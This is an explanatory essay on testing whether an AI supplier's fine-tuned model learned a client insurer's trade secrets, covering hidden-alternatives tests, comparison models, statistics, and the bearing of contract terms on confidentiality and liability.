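| Place to sue | Arbitration, but either side may seek an injunction | Arbitration, except for some injunctions, including against infringement of intellectual property |

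The rule on feedback could matter a great deal to the insurer. If a claims handler tells the model in her next message that it should have offered to settle, that message is an input, which both contracts protect. If she writes the same thing in a comment box under the answer, the supplier could call it feedback and use it freely. Neither contract settles whether the comment is an input or feedback.

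OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, override the agreement where the two conflict, but do not define "develop or improve". Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer that turns on Development Partner Mode allows Anthropic to train on its data, so an examiner should find out who controlled the settings. Anthropic also lets customers fine-tune a model on their own files, but only for their own use.

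A supplier might also learn from customers without training on their files. In *Continual Learning*, Arjun Karanam describes sampling the statistical patterns in customers' data and generating artificial data to match. Karanam, who co-founded Trajectory, a company that helps other companies' AI agents learn from use, presents this as a way to avoid training on customer data. The method may well protect individuals, but artificial claims that matched the insurer's real ones closely enough could still teach a model its settlement rule, and it is doubtful that a ban on training on "inputs" would cover them. Dinneen and Vagle suggest that contracts list what a supplier may do with customer information, including anything derived from it, and forbid the rest.

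Smaller vendors often ask for much more. The law firm Venable's *Contracting for AI Model Training* warns that permission to "improve", "build" or "enhance" a service can authorize training. It also notes that a vendor can train a private copy of the model for one customer, which keeps the learning away from competitors but gives up some of the benefit of a shared model. At the strict end, Terms.Law's *AI In NDAs* (2025) offers a clause that treats weights as confidential if they could reveal confidential information, and applies the usual exception for unaided memory only to people.

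### The list of facts

Suppose the insurer's supplier is a software company that adapts a general model to claims work. The contract requires the supplier to keep the insurer's information confidential but also allows it to use customer data "to improve the services". For two years the supplier fine-tunes the model on the insurer's claims files and on its staff's corrections. It then sells the product to a rival insurer, which soon starts making early offers on the same kinds of claims. The insurer's expert searches the model's answers for copied sentences and finds none.

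Before anyone prompts the model again, the insurer writes down 260 specific facts about how it handles claims. Ankura's *AI and Trade Secret Protection* advises companies to do this before a dispute starts, because a list written during litigation tends to look tailored to the evidence. The consultancy also recommends recording what the company tried and abandoned, which can be as valuable as what it kept.

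An independent claims specialist then removes every fact that outsiders know or could easily find.

| Fact on the insurer's list | Keep it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early offers stop at an expected cost of $8,000 | Yes | Only the internal manual gives the figure |
| The insurer tried scoring the tone of claimants' letters, and dropped it | Yes | Nobody outside the firm knew of the trial |
| Roofs over 15 years old need an inspection | No | The insurer's public guide for policyholders includes it |
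| The hourly rate of a repair firm | No | The firm may tell anyone it likes |
| "A faster approach to small claims" | No | No answer could be wrong |

The specialist also merges facts that follow from one another. If a dozen entries all depend on the same ten-day limit, a model that has learned the limit would get all of them right, and the score would exaggerate how much it knows. Merging leaves 200 facts. The specialist has to finish the list before seeing any scores, since otherwise the insurer could drop the facts that the model doesn't know.

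### Hiding each fact among alternatives

The tester turns every fact into a question with 20 possible answers, one of them true. For the $8,000 limit, the options can be every whole thousand from $1,000 to $20,000. For a fact that isn't a number, a claims manager from another firm writes 19 alternatives that a sensible insurer might have chosen. A model that guesses will get about 10 of the 200 questions right, and usually between 4 and 16.

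This hidden-alternatives test suits facts and methods because the wording of the answer doesn't matter. The test supplies the true answer, and the model only has to prefer it to the alternatives, so the test can detect knowledge that would hardly ever come out in ordinary use. A good score therefore doesn't show that the rival received anything.

The questions should describe the work without naming the insurer, because the rival's staff would just ask how to handle a claim. If the supplier removed the insurer's name from the files before training, as in Brown's example, the model may also have learned the practice without learning whose it was. The tester can run a second version that names the insurer, but should report the two scores separately.

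The supplier's model and a comparison model get the same questions in the same order. The supplier makes the comparison model by repeating its fine-tuning without the insurer's files and corrections, which is the idea behind counterfactual memorization. Whoever runs the questions should not know which model is which. The test also puts 200 secrets on the supplier's computers, so the insurer needs a court order or a contract that keeps the questions confidential and bars anyone from training on them.

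### Thirty right against eleven

Suppose the supplier's model gets 30 answers right and the comparison model gets 11. A model that was only guessing would get 30 or more right less than once in ten million tries. The comparison model's score is just as important because it is close to the 10 expected from guessing. This shows that general skill and the supplier's other data don't produce these answers, and that the alternatives don't give them away.

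The tester should then compare the two models question by question. Suppose both models got the same 6 questions right, only the supplier's model got 24 others right, and only the comparison model got 5 others right. If neither model had an advantage, those 29 questions would split about evenly, and a split of 24 to 5 or better for the supplier's model would occur about once in 3,700 tries.

Thirty right answers do not mean that the model learned 30 facts, because some were lucky. If a model knows $k$ of the facts and guesses the rest, its expected score is

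$$k+\frac{200-k}{20}$$

A score of 30 gives $k\approx21$, and a score of 11 gives $k\approx1$. So the model probably learned about 20 of the 200 facts from the insurer's files, and about 9 of its 30 right answers were lucky guesses. This estimate is rough because a model that has partly learned a fact may rule out some of the alternatives.

The insurer still has to tell a court which facts the model learned. To identify them, the tester can ask the 30 questions again with new alternatives. A lucky answer has about a 1 in 20 chance of being right again, so probably at most one of the nine will be right in a second round. A few lucky answers may be repeated because the model tends to pick round numbers, but the comparison model would probably have the same tendency. If the supplier's model picks $8,000 in all five rounds and the comparison model does not, the insurer has a specific item for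 its complaint.

The supplier may reply that its model failed to learn nine-tenths of the list. That would be a good answer to an accusation that the model had learned the insurer's whole business, but a poor one to a claim about the $8,000 limit, because a single fact can be a trade secret.

### Thirty right against twenty-eight

Now suppose the comparison model gets 28 right. The supplier's model still scores three times what guessing would give, and an expert who tested only that model would reach the same conclusion as before. But the comparison model, which never trained on the insurer's files, does nearly as well. If both models got 22 of the same questions right, the supplier's model was ahead on 8 and behind on 6, and chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about 40% of the time.

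The most likely explanation is that much of the list is trade knowledge that the specialist failed to remove. The next step is to look for public sources for the facts that both models reproduce, and to drop those facts from the claim. Keeping them would be a mistake for the insurer, because the supplier could run the same test.

Another explanation to rule out is that the true answers are easy to spot, for example because the insurer's figures are precise and the alternatives are round. The tester can check by showing a model the 20 options without the question. If it still picks the true answer much more often than one time in 20, the alternatives need rewriting.

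The supplier may also have trained on another client's files that contain the same facts. In that case, a second comparison model trained without any client's files would score close to 11. If it still gets 28 right, the facts are probably common in the trade.

A near-tie is also weak evidence that the model learned nothing from the insurer. With 200 questions, a lead of fewer than about ten is hard to distinguish from luck, so the model could have learned three or four of the insurer's facts without the test detecting it.

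### New claims and general performance

A model could score 11 on the facts and still apply the insurer's method, just as an experienced claims handler may follow a rule she couldn't state. To check for this, the tester invents claims of a kind that appears nowhere in the files, such as damage by delivery drones. Sixty fall just inside the insurer's limits for an early offer, and another sixty fall just outside because the claimant hired a lawyer on day 11 or the expected cost is $8,300.

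| Model | Early offers on the 60 claims inside the limits | Early offers on the 60 outside |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's model | 48 | 9 |
| Comparison model | 10 | 8 |
| A model that had merely become keener to settle | 48 | 45 |

The claims outside the limits are needed to distinguish a model that had learned the insurer's rule from one that had learned to be generous. The supplier's model changes its advice where the insurer's rule does, and the comparison model doesn't.

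The tester also needs to know whether the insurer's files improved the model's work in general. Suppose outside examiners grade answers to 500 questions about other kinds of insurance, without knowing which model wrote them. The supplier's model gets 78% right and the comparison model 71%. The seven-point gap has a margin of error of about five points, so the files probably made the model better at insurance work. The insurer paid for some of that improvement, but it looks like general skill, which trade secret law would probably leave with the supplier.

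The supplier may then argue that a better model works out better rules, and that this explains the 30 right answers too. The tester can check this by giving the hidden-alternatives test to a stronger model that never had the insurer's files. If a public model gets 85% on the general questions but only 12 on the facts, greater skill doesn't produce the facts.

### What each finding supports

| Finding | What it supports | What it does not show | Next step |
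|---|---|---|---|
| 30 facts against 11 | The insurer's files taught the model some of the facts | That all 30 are secrets, or that the rival received any | Repeat the 30 questions with new alternatives, and search the rival's logs |
| 30 against 28 | Much of the list is known in the trade | That the model learned nothing from the insurer | Check the alternatives, look for public sources and shorten the list |
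| 11 against 11 | The model hasn't learned many of the listed facts | That it hasn't learned the method | Test new claims |
| The advice changes at the insurer's limits, and the comparison model's doesn't | The model learned the rule from the files | That the rule is secret, or that the supplier did wrong | Read the contract and check who else knew the rule |
| General performance rose, but the facts and method are level | The supplier gained general skill | Misappropriation of a secret | Check whether the contract banned training altogether |
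| Everything rose | The supplier gained both skill and specific content | That the skill explains the facts | Test a stronger model that never had the files |

The table assumes that the results held up when the supplier trained each version several times.

### Without a comparison model

If the supplier has deleted the data it would need to train a comparison model, it may still have the version of the model from before the insurer became a client. That version is a decent substitute, but the comparison will also reflect anything else the supplier added later.

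Otherwise the insurer can use its own facts as controls. Suppose its marine department never used the supplier's product. The tester writes 200 questions from that department's manual in the same way, and the model gets 11 right, compared with 30 for the facts in the files. If the two sets were equally hard, chance would produce a gap that large about once in a thousand tries. But the marine questions could be harder if that department has odder rules, so staff at other firms should try both sets to confirm that they do about equally badly on each.

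Facts that have changed are also useful. If the insurer raised its limit from $8,000 to $9,000 after leaving the supplier, a model that still prefers $8,000 has probably learned from the old files, because a newspaper or a rival's public announcement would be more likely to give the current figure.

The tester can also give the 200 questions to 20 experienced claims managers who have never worked for the insurer and have signed confidentiality agreements. If they average 11 right, the facts aren't common knowledge in the trade. After the conveyor case, a court might well find this result more persuasive than an expert's opinion. But it wouldn't show what the model learned, because a model is trained on far more text than any claims manager has read.

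### If the supplier refuses access

The insurer can still test the product that the rival buys, though with less certainty, because search tools, stored instructions and filters may all affect the answers. Karanam says that suppliers should often keep a fact in the material around the model instead of training it into the weights, so the $8,000 limit could come from a stored note. Where the limit is stored makes no difference to the rival, but a note is easy to delete, unlike a rule in the weights.

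The insurer's lawyer should read the product's terms before anyone sends a question. Anthropic's contract forbids customers to reverse engineer its services, and OpenAI's definition of reverse engineering includes extracting the model. Asking 200 multiple-choice questions about claims probably doesn't count as either, but a supplier that objected could suspend the account mid-test. The tester should also record the date of every run, because the supplier may replace the model at any time.

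The best comparison from outside is with other companies' public models. If five of them get between 8 and 13 facts right and the supplier's product gets 30, a judge would have a good reason to order access. Under both contracts in the table above, the insurer might have to ask an arbitrator for that order. OpenAI's contract would probably let the insurer seek a trade-secret injunction in court, since it counts trade secrets as intellectual property.

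A supplier may have an honest reason to refuse, because its training data includes other clients' files. A neutral expert can run the tests on the supplier's computers and report only the scores. This also protects the insurer, which doesn't want to show its list to the supplier's engineers.

### A secret made of known steps

The specialist would lose some secrets by removing public facts from the list. Suppose every insurer knows eight checks for a suspicious claim, and this insurer gets good results by making five of them in a particular order. Each check is public, so the specialist would remove them all, and the combination would be lost. Dinneen and Vagle note that the law can protect a combination of known items, but only if its value comes from being secret.

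The tester therefore has to treat the combination as a single item. It is better to ask each model 1,000 times to design a procedure for suspicious claims, with the eight checks listed in random order, and count how often it chooses the insurer's five in the insurer's order, than to ask one question with 19 rival combinations, which a guess would get right one time in 20. There are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 6,720 ways to choose and order five checks. Many of them would make little sense, so a chance match is more likely than one in 6,720, and the comparison model's score is a better guide to how likely it is.

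If the supplier's model produces the combination 140 times and the comparison model 3 times, the supplier's model probably learned it from the files. If both produce it 140 times, an experienced insurer could probably work it out too. The answers may also show that every model puts four of the five checks in that order and only the position of the fifth is unusual. In that case, the insurer's secret is much smaller than it thought, and its lawyers should claim only the position of the fifth check.

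### What no test of the model can settle

The scores bear on two legal questions: whether the supplier used the insurer's information, and whether competitors know that information or could easily get it. A score of 30 against 11 is good evidence that the supplier used it. On the second question, a comparison model that got 28 right would badly damage the claim. In both contracts in the table, the confidentiality duties do not cover anything the supplier developed independently, so a comparison model that produced the same facts would also support a defence of independent development.

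Scores don't show whether the supplier was allowed to do what it did. In the invented case, the contract let the supplier use customer data "to improve the services", and the supplier will say that this covers everything it did. The insurer will answer that its information was confidential under the same contract, and that it never agreed to let the supplier use its limits to improve a rival's claims handling. The insurer's argument seems stronger for the $8,000 limit than for the seven-point rise in general performance, which appears to be the kind of improvement the clause describes.

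McCabe argues that customers can't see what a model learns from them or tell, when they sign, what that learning is worth, and he wants judges to consider both problems before enforcing such terms. Courts may still decide that an insurer with its own lawyers should have read the clause.

Secrecy also depends on how the insurer behaved. If its staff had discussed the ten-day limit at industry conferences, or put it in letters to claimants' lawyers, the limit would not be a secret, even with a perfect score on the test.

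The amount a client could recover may depend more on the contract than on the model. Under terms like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, an insurer that paid $300,000 in fees over the past year could generally recover no more than that for a breach of confidence, unless a court refused to apply the limit. OpenAI's terms would let the insurer claim lost profits within that limit, and they remove the limit if the supplier acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

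The rival is probably not liable, because its staff asked a product they had paid for how to handle a claim and had no reason to suspect that the advice came from a competitor's files. The insurer could change that by sending the rival the test results, but it would have to describe the rule in enough detail for the rival to stop using it.
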